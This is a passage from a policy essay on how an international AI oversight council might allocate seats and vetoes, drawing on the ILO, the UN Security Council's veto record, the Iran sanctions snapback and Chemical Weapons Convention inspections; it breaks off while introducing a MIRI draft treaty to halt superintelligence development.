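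The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, has used a similar test since 1919. Governments hold 28 of the 56 seats on its Governing Body, and employers and workers share the rest. Ten of the 28 government seats go to "Members of chief industrial importance", currently Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States. The Governing Body decides which states these are, but an impartial committee must consider the question first. A state that disagrees can appeal to the ILO's full conference, where every member has delegates.

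In 1919 the ILO's organisers ranked countries on measures such as industrial workforce, horsepower and railways, some of them relative to population or area, and left India out. India appealed, and in 1922 the Council of the League, which then settled such disputes, replaced Switzerland and Denmark with India and Canada. The ILO therefore seated India as a major power while it was still a colony, but the UN, founded a generation later, did not give it a permanent seat on the Security Council.

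Even so, the ILO's list now changes rarely. South Korea has a larger manufacturing sector than Italy or Britain and is not on it. In 1986 the ILO adopted an amendment to abolish the ten reserved seats, but it needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including at least five of the ten states that hold those seats, and it had not entered into force by 2025. The states that first pass a test gain an interest in keeping the result, even though a test is easier to update than a list of names.

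### Which states each test would seat

Drafters of an AI body could assign guaranteed seats by computing capacity, where frontier developers are based, control of the chip supply chain, population or financial contributions. The table shows roughly which states would take five such seats, based on 2025 and 2026 figures.

| Test | States it would seat | How to game it | Rewards racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
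| Computing capacity | United States, China, then a close and changing group that might include Japan, France and the United Arab Emirates | Subsidise foreign-owned data centres; count old chips | Yes |
| Home of frontier developers | United States and China; France and a few others if the bar is low | Fund one large model; attract a company's headquarters | Yes, most directly |
| Chip supply chain | United States, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, and Taiwan or Germany | Restrict exports to prove one's importance | Little, but it rewards chokepoints |
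| Population | India, China, United States, Indonesia, Pakistan | Hardly possible | No |
| Financial contribution | United States, China, Japan, Germany, United Kingdom | Pay just before seats are allotted | No, but seats are for sale |

Computing capacity is the closest match to the IAEA's test. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked and China about 15%. The data covered only a fraction of the world's capacity, and one large project could change the ranking below second place. The rule would also need to specify whether a data centre in Abu Dhabi run by an American company counts towards the United Arab Emirates or the United States. The host government can cut off the electricity, while the owner controls who uses the chips. Counting by location would let states raise their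 rank by subsidising data centres, while counting by ownership would give the United States an even larger share and leave many host states with nothing.

If permanent seats go to states with major AI developers, the membership depends on the threshold. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe, all French. A threshold low enough to admit France would let another government qualify by paying a national company to train one large model. Some developers are also hard to assign to one state. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California, so the British and American governments could both claim it.

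Control of the supply chain is a more stable test. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. South Korean companies lead in making the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese and German firms supply essential equipment and parts. But this test could leave out China, the state whose consent an AI body most needs after the United States. It would also reward states for threatening to withhold supplies.

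A test based on supply is also hard to apply to Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Taiwan has had no place in the UN since the 1971 vote, and Beijing regards it as part of China. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes essential chip suppliers founding members but leaves out Taiwan to improve the chances that China will join. The choice is understandable, but it excludes the most important supplier, and the drafters would be setting aside their own test for political reasons, as the IAEA Board did in 1977.

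Population is hard to fake, and using it to assign seats doesn't encourage anyone to build more AI. But three of the five states seated this way would have no frontier developer to restrain. Financial contributions can be counted precisely, and the UN's assessments for 2025 to 2027 put the United States at 22% and China at about 20%. However, states don't always pay what they are assessed, and the United States owed the UN well over a billion dollars in 2025. If a charter counted voluntary payments instead, a rich state could buy a seat.

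Drafters could also borrow an existing list of states, such as the G20. Wang (2025), in *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges*, proposes giving every G20 member a lasting seat on the Council, partly to avoid a new argument about who deserves one. G20 members produce over 85% of world output, but the G7 finance ministers chose them in 1999 without a published formula, so drafters would still be giving seats to named states rather than applying a formula.

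The United States passes all of these tests and China passes four, so the choice of test mostly determines which other states get seats. Seats based only on capability would go almost entirely to states that already have a good deal of it. That is a reason to combine computing capacity with the IAEA's regional rule, which would guarantee a seat each to the leading states in Africa and Latin America, even though neither has a frontier developer.

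### Whether a test would speed up the race

Giving seats to states with frontier AI capability rewards them for acquiring it. This would have little effect on the United States and China, which have far larger reasons to build advanced AI. It would matter more to a middle-sized power deciding whether to pay for its own frontier model, especially if the seat carried a veto. It is hard to find a state that built up its nuclear industry to win a seat on the IAEA Board, which is mildly reassuring, but those seats carry no veto and so were never worth much.

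One way to remove the incentive is a cut-off date, as in the NPT. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so India did not gain that status by testing one in 1974. A cut-off date for AI would likewise leave latecomers no seat to gain by racing, but it would fix the membership as firmly as naming the states does, and India has never accepted the NPT's division between nuclear-weapon states and the rest. A moving average over several years would deter racing less but would let the membership change.

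Drafters could instead attach duties to the seat, so that any state above a computing threshold would join the council and have to open its large data centres to inspection. Some states would then have a reason to understate their capacity. With or without such duties, drafters could not rely on self-reported figures. The ILO is a better model than the IAEA because it has an impartial committee do the measuring and lets states appeal to the whole membership, whereas the IAEA's sitting Board judges its own successors.

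### The case for a very small founding group

Forethought's note argues for starting with a handful of democracies. The founders would be the United States, its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and four countries that supply chips. A small group can agree faster and add members later. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which the plan is modelled, began in 1964 with eleven countries and had about eighty members within a decade. The plan also has to suit the United States, which could otherwise go ahead alone. Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small, because the Five Eyes states already share sensitive information and each additional government makes it harder to keep model weights from being stolen.

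The note concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It excludes China from the founders because it presumes that Washington would not accept China, and it admits that an arrangement without China could lead to racing or conflict. China could join later, but only under rules written without it. The Baruch Plan failed in similar circumstances.

The secrecy argument is sound for a joint project that trains models and stores their weights, like the one Forethought proposes. It is much weaker for a body that writes standards or receives incident reports, since little of that work needs to be secret. Inspectors see sensitive material, but a charter can limit access to it to a small technical staff without restricting the council's membership.

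A list of members chosen quickly can also be hard to change later. At Dumbarton Oaks, three governments agreed on a list in a few weeks, and Cadogan's assurance that it could always be amended helped to end the discussion. To avoid this problem, Forethought's draft treaty is interim, with permanent arrangements due by 2045 or within five years of the development of AGI (AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people), whichever comes sooner. But by then the founders would control the most powerful technology in the world and would have little reason to bargain. Drafters who want a small group for the sake of speed should write the test for later members into the first treaty, while the founders still need other states to sign.

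## Weigh what the veto gained and what it cost

Defenders of the veto say that the strongest states would not have joined the UN, or stayed in it, without the veto. If they are right, an AI oversight body may need something similar to bring in the United States and China. Their case is strong for the Soviet Union in 1945, but it justifies a narrower veto than the one in the Charter.

### What the founders learned from the League

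Except on procedure and a few other matters, the League of Nations' Council and Assembly could decide only if all the members present agreed. By James's count, that meant up to 15 vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly. In October 1931, after Japan invaded Manchuria, thirteen Council members called on it to withdraw its troops. Japan voted no, so the call had no legal force. Japan gave notice to leave the League in 1933.

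The United States stayed out even though it would have had a veto too. President Woodrow Wilson had backed unanimity partly to reassure the Senate. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge objected mainly to Article X of the League's Covenant, under which members agreed to preserve each other's territory and independence. That duty came with membership, and no later vote could remove it. Likewise, if an AI treaty itself obliged members to admit inspectors, a veto over later decisions would not satisfy a government that objected to the inspectors.

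The League expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland, under a rule that did not count the vote of the state facing expulsion. Stalin still resented the expulsion when he negotiated the UN Charter, and James notes that Stalin used it to justify a broad veto. Under the Charter, the General Assembly can expel a member only if the Security Council recommends it, so a permanent member can block its own expulsion.

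Wartime planners concluded that the League had too many vetoes and no way to order military action. They kept the veto only for the few states whose forces would do most of the enforcing.

### From Yalta to San Francisco

At Dumbarton Oaks in 1944 the great powers agreed that each of them should have a veto. They disagreed on whether a great power should vote on a dispute it was involved in. The British and Americans thought it should not, and Gromyko insisted that it should. The published proposals left the voting rules blank.

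Roosevelt sent Stalin a compromise that December, and Stalin accepted it at the Yalta conference in February 1945. The compromise became Article 27 of the Charter, which required seven votes in a Council of eleven. A great power could stop the Council from acting against it but not from discussing what it had done. In return, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to support separate General Assembly seats for Ukraine and Belarus, which were then Soviet republics.

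The agreement nearly failed at the San Francisco conference, where fifty states drew up the Charter between April and June 1945. Britain and the United States had both considered weakening or even dropping the veto, and the Soviet Union objected, according to Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter*. In late May the Soviet delegation argued that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. President Harry Truman asked his envoy Harry Hopkins, who was in Moscow, to raise the matter with Stalin, and Stalin gave way on 6 June.

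Smaller states also objected and sent the sponsoring governments a list of 23 questions about how the veto would work. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the opposition. He accepted a veto over sanctions and force, but not over investigating disputes or trying to settle them peacefully. The four sponsoring governments (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) replied in a joint statement on 7 June. They argued that even an investigation could start a "chain of events" ending in enforcement, so the veto had to apply to every step after discussion. They also pointed out that five elected members voting together could block a decision.

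The American delegate Tom Connally, a senator from Texas, was blunter. He tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the delegates and told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would have no Charter.

Evatt's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and five delegations absent. In a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, called the vote "remarkable evidence of general approval". That overstates the support for an amendment that lost two to one, but the twenty opponents were a minority of the fifty delegations. Belgium, Canada and India abstained after saying they broadly agreed with Australia. The committee then adopted the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. The following year, several Latin American governments took offence when delegates to the General Assembly suggested that the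 abstainers had given in to pressure.

Accounts differ on what the smaller states gained. University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference* says they generally failed to cut back the veto, enlarge the Assembly's powers or win it the right to interpret the Charter. Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History* credits Evatt with widening the Assembly's role and securing commitments on living standards and employment. The Assembly gained the right to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, but not the power to bind states on peace and security. Most later attempts to get around the veto have relied on that right.

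### Whether the strongest states would have stayed out

James thinks the number of vetoes, who held them and what they covered could all have turned out differently. Many histories of the UN, though, take it as settled that the veto was necessary. James quotes the jurist Richard Goldstone, who writes that there is "no question" that four of the five permanent members would have refused to join without permanent seats and the veto.

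The evidence that a great power would have stayed out without a veto is strongest for the Soviet Union. It expected to be outvoted in a Council full of American allies, had already been expelled from the League, and resisted limits on the veto at every stage. American leaders also wanted a veto. Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state, told senators in 1944 that the United States would not remain in the organisation for a day without one. He had reason to exaggerate because he was trying to win their votes, but many senators remembered the fight over Article X of the League Covenant. Little evidence suggests that Britain, France or China would have stayed out.

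We can't know how the UN would have fared without the veto, but other international bodies offer some evidence. The League of Nations shows that a veto is not enough to keep great powers in, since the United States never joined and Japan, Germany and Italy left, even though membership came with a veto. There is only weak evidence that great powers leave bodies where a majority can outvote them. The Soviet Union walked out of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1949 and stayed away for years. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of December. But a great power gives up much less by leaving a technical agency than by leaving the Security Council, and US complaints were more about money and politics than voting rules.

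Defenders also credit the veto with keeping peace between the permanent members. Connally told the General Assembly in 1946 that any Council decision taken against the determined opposition of one of them would mean war. Major powers have not fought each other directly on the scale of 1914 or 1939 since then, but nuclear weapons would explain that at least as well.

The governments that use the veto most still value it. In September 2026, when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey proposed a Council with no permanent members, the Kremlin's spokesman called the veto a very important part of the UN's structure, according to The News International's *Russia pushes UN Security Council expansion as Erdogan challenges veto power* (2026).

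The Soviet Union would probably have refused to join a Council that could order force against it. It is much less likely to have refused for lack of a veto on new members, which accounts for about a third of the vetoes it cast. Stalin also made concessions on the scope of the veto twice, at Yalta and in June 1945, and the Soviet Union still signed the Charter. Washington and Beijing would probably demand a veto over orders that bind their own AI developers. But drafters don't have to assume that either would refuse to join without a veto over publishing a report or admitting a new member.

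### The record in numbers

The table below adds the two vetoed drafts of autumn 2026 to the totals in *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which runs to 7 April. The last column leaves out the 60 vetoes that blocked applications for UN membership.

| Permanent member | 1946–1989 | 1990 to November 2026 | Total | Excluding membership votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 114 | 44 | 158 | 107 |
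| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 | 87 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 20 | 23 | 21 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 232 | 91 | 323 | 263 |

The 323 vetoes blocked only 267 proposals, because two or three permanent members sometimes vetoed the same proposal. The Soviet Union cast more than a hundred vetoes before the United States cast its first, in March 1970. By then newly independent states had joined the UN in large numbers, and Washington could no longer count on a majority. Britain and France last used the veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of its invasion of Panama.

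Permanent members have become more willing to use the veto in the past fifteen years. They have blocked 61 draft resolutions since the start of 2000, 47 of them since the start of 2011, according to Sievers and Daws's handbook. Their *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (2025) shows that most of the 61 concerned Syria or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

Other tallies differ slightly. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 162 vetoes by Russia and 95 by the United States as of August 2026. A few votes took place in private, and counting rules vary for votes on parts of a text. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) does not count a permanent member's no vote as a veto if the draft lacked the votes to pass anyway.

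Vetoes look rare among the Council's votes. *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, by Dreher, Lang and colleagues, compiles the votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions from 1946 to 2015. The Council adopted 2,259 of them, or 89%. Permanent members vetoed 230, or 9%, and 41 fell short of the required majority. Finding many of the 41 required searching UN archives and meeting minutes, which suggests that governments seldom force a vote they expect to lose even without a veto.

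### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

The veto has mattered most in wars that involve a permanent member or its close ally. On 25 February 2022, the day after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored the invasion and had eleven votes in favour. That September it vetoed another, against its annexation of four Ukrainian regions.

The United States vetoed six draft resolutions and one amendment on the war in Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025. Most had overwhelming support. Security Council Report's *The Security Council Veto* lists two votes, in December 2023 and February 2024, in which thirteen members voted in favour and only Britain abstained. On 25 March 2024, more than five months after the first American veto, the United States abstained and the Council demanded a ceasefire for the rest of Ramadan. The vetoes delayed a demand that the parties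 then ignored, but an earlier demand with American support might have carried more weight.

China and Russia vetoed a draft on Iran and the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026. On 17 September they vetoed an American draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran that had come back into force a year earlier. The vote was 11 to 2, with Somalia and Pakistan abstaining (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*). The sanctions are still in effect, but the Council no longer has a panel to report on who is breaking them.

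Russia has ended two other monitoring bodies in this way. In 2017 it vetoed three attempts to renew a body that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the experts who tracked sanctions on North Korea, while it was buying North Korean arms. When a mandate lapses unless the Council renews it, any permanent member can end it, including one the inspectors are investigating. An AI inspectorate with a yearly mandate would have the same weakness if the leading AI states could veto its renewal.

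The veto can also end a mission overnight when nobody in the Council wants that. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975. The draft would have closed the UN's peacekeeping mission there by the following April. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. The American vote against it did not count as a veto because the draft was six votes short of the nine it needed. The 35-year-old mission's mandate expired the next day (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*).

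### What the counts leave out

Counting vetoes understates their effect, because the threat of one is often enough to keep a draft from a vote. Security Council Report's *The Veto* explains that these abandoned drafts leave few traces because a draft usually becomes an official document only once its sponsors expect it to pass. Sponsors also weaken drafts until no permanent member objects, and the weakened text then counts as a success in the statistics. The Council took no significant action on the American war in Vietnam or Russia's wars in Chechnya, though permanent members cast almost no vetoes over these wars.

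Disputes between permanent members also delay business that nobody vetoes. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that a quarrel over the Iran sanctions left the Council without agreed committee leaders eight months into 2026, a record delay.

The counts are also inflated in other ways. Some sponsors put a draft to a vote knowing that a permanent member will veto it, to embarrass that member or to put its position on record. The three Russian vetoes on the Syrian chemical weapons body blocked one decision, and the Soviet Union vetoed some countries' membership applications several times. Japan and Italy, whose applications were vetoed, still joined the UN within a few years.

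A veto also matters less if states would have behaved the same way without it. The General Assembly has repeatedly told Russia to leave Ukraine, and Russia has ignored it. Even a binding Security Council resolution would have needed states willing to enforce it against a nuclear power. In such cases the veto reflects a limit on the Council's power that would exist under any voting rule. The veto does the clearest harm when it blocks a resolution that would have changed something by itself, such as one renewing the mandates of the expert panels, whose staff could then have gone on working.

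### Which conflicts the Council takes up, and how fast

Beardsley and Schmidt (2012), in *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?*, examined UN involvement in international crises from 1945 to 2002. They found that the severity of a crisis and the danger of escalation explained the UN's response better than the permanent members' interests did.

Some civil wars reach the Security Council's agenda within days, others take years, and some never do. *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) uses survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, to estimate what affects that speed. The permanent members' interests mattered but did not determine it. Conflicts that killed more civilians or spilled over borders arrived sooner. The elected members' interests and the extent of disagreement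 among members also had an effect.

These findings are encouraging, but they cover the stage where the veto is weakest. Adding an item to the agenda is a procedural decision, so no member can veto it. The Council could discuss Syria in 2011, but Russia and China vetoed draft resolutions on the conflict that October and again the following February. Studies of the agenda do not show how many civil wars would have led to sanctions or peacekeepers if no state could have blocked them. That would be hard to study, because the drafts needed to find out were never written.

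An AI body could copy the part of the Council's design that works by letting any group of members put an incident on the agenda and allowing no member to prevent its discussion. The leading AI states would then have to answer questions in front of the others, even when they could block a decision.

### Ways around the veto

Governments have tried to get around the veto since the UN's first decade. In November 1950, after Soviet vetoes had blocked Council action over the Korean War, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. The resolution allows the Assembly to take up a threat to peace at once and recommend measures, including the use of force, when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. The Council can call an emergency session of the Assembly by a procedural vote, which permanent members cannot veto.

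The best-known success came in 1956, when Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal. Britain and France vetoed a call for a ceasefire, but they could not veto the Council's 7–2 vote to send the matter to the Assembly. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the first armed UN peacekeeping force, and the attackers withdrew. The United States' refusal to support the falling pound probably did more to change British minds. In the same month the Assembly called on the Soviet Union to leave Hungary, but Soviet troops stayed.

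Later sessions have had little direct effect. In 1982, after an American veto, the Assembly condemned Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights, which Israel still holds. In March 2022 it voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Such votes show how isolated a government is and give others some political cover to impose their own sanctions. The Assembly can only make recommendations, which work when powerful states already want to act on them.

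Strong states have also acted without the Council. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop the Yugoslav campaign against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. NATO members did not ask the Council for authorisation because they expected Russia and China to refuse. Russia then proposed a resolution condemning the bombing, but the Council rejected it by 12 votes to 3. In June, once Yugoslavia had given in, the Council put Kosovo under UN administration. An independent commission led by Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham later called the intervention "illegal but legitimate".

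The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 after withdrawing a draft resolution that would have cleared the way for force. They blamed France's threat to veto it, but the draft would probably have failed anyway because it had only four firm supporters and needed nine votes. The war went ahead with much less international support than the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised. The veto did not restrain the United States in Kosovo in 1999 or in Iraq in 2003. Weaker states can rarely act without the Council's approval. Russia has since cited Kosovo to defend its actions in Ukraine.

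Governments have sometimes moved the work to a body without a veto. After the UN body investigating chemical attacks in Syria closed, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let its staff identify who was responsible for attacks. When the North Korea panel ended, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. The chemical weapons arrangement kept more of the UN's legitimacy because it relied on a treaty that nearly every state has joined. The North Korea team was quick to set up, but its members are the United States and its allies, so China and Russia can easily dismiss its reports.

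A more recent rule is meant to make the veto more embarrassing to use. General Assembly resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein proposed and the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 April 2022, requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of every veto. The state that cast the veto may speak first but cannot be compelled to speak. The Assembly's president sends a summary of the discussion to the Council, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Assembly president Khalilur Rahman told the October debate on Iran that the mechanism "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action".

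The debates do produce some information. When the Assembly discussed the Western Sahara veto on 10 November 2026, Latvia explained that its vote for the American draft did not mean it recognised Moroccan sovereignty, according to *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias* (García, 2026). The Assembly took no decision that day. There is no sign that the rule has deterred vetoes. Permanent members vetoed 15 drafts in the four years and seven months before the rule and 20 in the same length of time since. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza account for much of the increase, so the comparison cannot show that the rule has had no effect.

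The oldest approach is to ask for restraint. In December 1946 the Assembly "earnestly" asked the permanent members not to let the veto hold up the Council's work, in a resolution reprinted in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Two modern pledges are more specific. In 2014 France and Mexico called on the permanent members to jointly agree not to use the veto in cases of genocide, crimes against humanity and large-scale war crimes. A group of small and medium-sized states drew up a code of conduct that covers the same crimes, but any state can sign it, since it concerns how a government would vote if it were on the Council. By January 2020, 120 states had signed it, including France and Britain.

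China, Russia and the United States have accepted neither pledge. France and Britain had not cast a veto for a quarter of a century when the two initiatives began, so they gave up very little by supporting them. The United States made a looser promise in September 2022, when its ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said it would use the veto only in "rare, extraordinary situations". It cast its first veto on Gaza thirteen months later. A voluntary pledge lets the veto's holder judge whether a situation qualifies, and governments tend to decide that their own cases do.

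## Choose who can block which decisions

A veto stops a decision, so its effect depends on what happens if the body decides nothing. A veto allows training to continue if developers may train AI models until the body orders them to stop, but it prevents training if they need the body's permission first. Drafters should therefore settle that default rule before they argue about who gets a veto.

### One breach under two defaults

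Suppose a treaty limits the computing power that developers may use to train a single model. Inspectors report that a developer in state A has passed the limit and is still training its model. State A and its rival, state B, each have a veto in the council that receives the report.

| | Training is allowed unless halted | Training is forbidden unless licensed |
|---|---|---|
| What the council would have to adopt | An order to stop | A licence to continue |
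| Effect of A's veto | Blocks the order | No help to A, which wants the licence |
| Effect of B's veto | No help to B, which wants the order | Blocks the licence |
| If the council is deadlocked | The run continues | The run must stop |

Suppose states A and B both hold vetoes in a body that oversees AI training. If training is allowed unless the body halts it, A can veto an order to halt its own training run, even when every other member votes for the order. Permanent members of the Security Council can likewise veto enforcement against themselves. If training is forbidden unless the body licenses it, A's veto cannot get it a licence, and B can veto the licence A needs. B might do so because the run is dangerous or because its own developers are behind, and other states could find it hard to tell which.

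State B's developers would need licences too, and State A could refuse them. The two states might trade approvals without examining either training run closely, or refuse every application until one of them left the treaty. Holds accumulated in much the same way in the oil-for-food committee.

A legal default depends on national governments to enforce it. If the council refuses a licence, A's government still has to stop its own developer. If it doesn't, the refusal puts A clearly in breach, which makes it easier for other governments to justify trade penalties.

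Drafters can also combine the two defaults. An inspectors' report could automatically stop the run for thirty days, after which it could resume unless the council extended the halt. A would lose a month but could veto an extension. If the halt instead lasted until the council lifted it, B could make it permanent by vetoing any decision to lift it.

Some Security Council measures expire unless the Council renews them, while others continue until it votes to end them. A veto can therefore end a peacekeeping mission with a one-year mandate by blocking its renewal, or keep sanctions with no end date in place by blocking their removal. Lawyers call the second case a "reverse veto". The Council imposed open-ended sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait. By the late 1990s France and Russia wanted to ease them, but they needed American and British consent, and most of the trade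 restrictions lasted until May 2003. Since 2000 the Council has put end dates on many of its sanctions measures.

### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States and its European allies wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, and they expected Russia or China to veto any attempt. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously that July, reversed the default. According to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, this was a deliberate way to avoid a veto by a permanent member. The procedure, known as the "snapback", worked as follows:

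1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council has thirty days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions apply again when the thirty days end.

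Keeping the sanctions lifted required the Council to pass a resolution, so any permanent member could bring them back by vetoing it, but none could use a veto to stop their return. The arrangement was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after President Trump had pulled out of the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, mostly arguing that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant. Neither the Council's president nor the Secretary-General took action. The US government announced that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government treated them as binding, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

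France, Germany and Britain had stayed in the deal, and they sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted for it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against and two abstained. France argued that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal and restricted international inspectors, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months to leave time for talks, and lost by the same margin. According to the UN Secretariat, the sanctions returned on 27 September. Neither vote involved a veto, because each draft got only four of the nine votes it needed.

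Russia and China did not accept the result, for several reasons:

- Russia's ambassador said that the three European states had skipped the deal's own dispute procedure and had broken Resolution 2231 themselves by imposing separate sanctions on Iran, as UN News (2025) reported.
- China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal in 2018, which had deprived Iran of the economic benefits it was promised.
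- Both argue that all the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire. After losing the second vote, Russia's representative declared that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

Britain replied that Resolution 2231 required only a notification by a participant that believed Iran was in breach. The wording supports this reading because it leaves the judgement to the notifying state. Russia's argument that a state in breach of the deal cannot invoke it has some merit as a principle, but the resolution set no such condition.

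Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could obstruct nearly everything the Council needed to do to apply them. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how they did this. In March 2026 they held up the Council's monthly programme of work because it included a briefing by the Iran sanctions committee, which they say no longer exists. They also objected to the committee's draft report, which needed consensus. Russia forced a procedural vote on whether to hold the briefing and lost 11 to 2. In April the two apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and turned down the experts the Secretariat had proposed. Their veto that September ended the expert panel's mandate. Two weeks after the veto, Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that the United States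 was seeking a new body to monitor the sanctions.

The World Trade Organization had a similar problem. Under the earlier trade rules, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Since 1995 members have had to adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus. The United States blocked new appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges were left to hear cases. Since then a losing government has been able to stall a ruling by filing an appeal that cannot be heard.

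A treaty that stops AI training automatically would also need to protect the staff and procedures the halt depends on. Inspectors could stay on until the council agreed on successors, and the last agreed budget could carry over. Liberia suggested something similar for Iran in June 2026, asking the Council to let the Secretariat report on the sanctions while members argued, according to UN Press' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The treaty should also specify who may trigger the halt and who certifies that it has taken effect. The 2020 dispute was largely about whether the United States could trigger the snapback, and in 2025 the Secretariat's view that the sanctions were back did not persuade two permanent members.

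Even a well-drafted default relies on governments to apply it. The European Union restored its own sanctions within days, but Russia and China say they have no duty to follow the UN measures. Iran rejected the measures as void and did not yield. The United States and Israel began military strikes on the country in February 2026.

### The duty to abstain

Another way to stop A from protecting itself is to take away its vote in its own case. Article 27(3) of the Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on Chapter VI decisions about peaceful settlement, but not on Chapter VII decisions about enforcement.

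Permanent members followed the rule at first. Britain and France did not vote in February 1946 on a draft about their troops in Syria and Lebanon. Britain did not vote in 1947 on its complaint that Albania was responsible for mines that had damaged two British destroyers. The last clear case usually cited is from 1960, when Argentina, then an elected member, did not vote on its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory.

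Since then, members that clearly seemed to be parties to a dispute have continued to vote. In January 1992 Britain, France and the United States voted for Resolution 731, which urged Libya to cooperate with their investigations into the bombing of two airliners. Libya objected that the three were parties to the dispute, but its objection had no effect. In February 2022 the sponsors of the draft deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine removed its reference to Chapter VII, which made it easier to argue that the duty to abstain applied. Russia vetoed the draft, and Norway said that Russia should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter.

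The rule has fallen out of use partly because it is easy to avoid. It applies to "disputes", but the Charter also lets the Council deal with "situations", and members can describe almost any conflict as a situation. The Council also seldom says it is acting under Chapter VI. If members disagree about whether a state is a party to a dispute, a permanent member may claim a veto over that question too. Governments also have little reason to insist on the rule, because they may want to vote in their own case one day.

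The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, avoids most of these problems. If one member asks for a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours. Neither the requesting state nor the state facing inspection can vote. The request identifies both states, so nobody needs to argue about what counts as a dispute. An AI treaty could likewise deny a vote to the state where the data centre is located and the state where the developer has its headquarters.

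Such a rule would not guarantee inspections. No government asked for one of these surprise inspections in the convention's first 25 years. The United States also passed a law in 1998 that allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, a veto the treaty did not give it.

### A council of the United States and China

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty built around a veto is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It proposes halting the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing systems. The four researchers who wrote it work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental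 task, would probably wipe out humanity if built with present methods.

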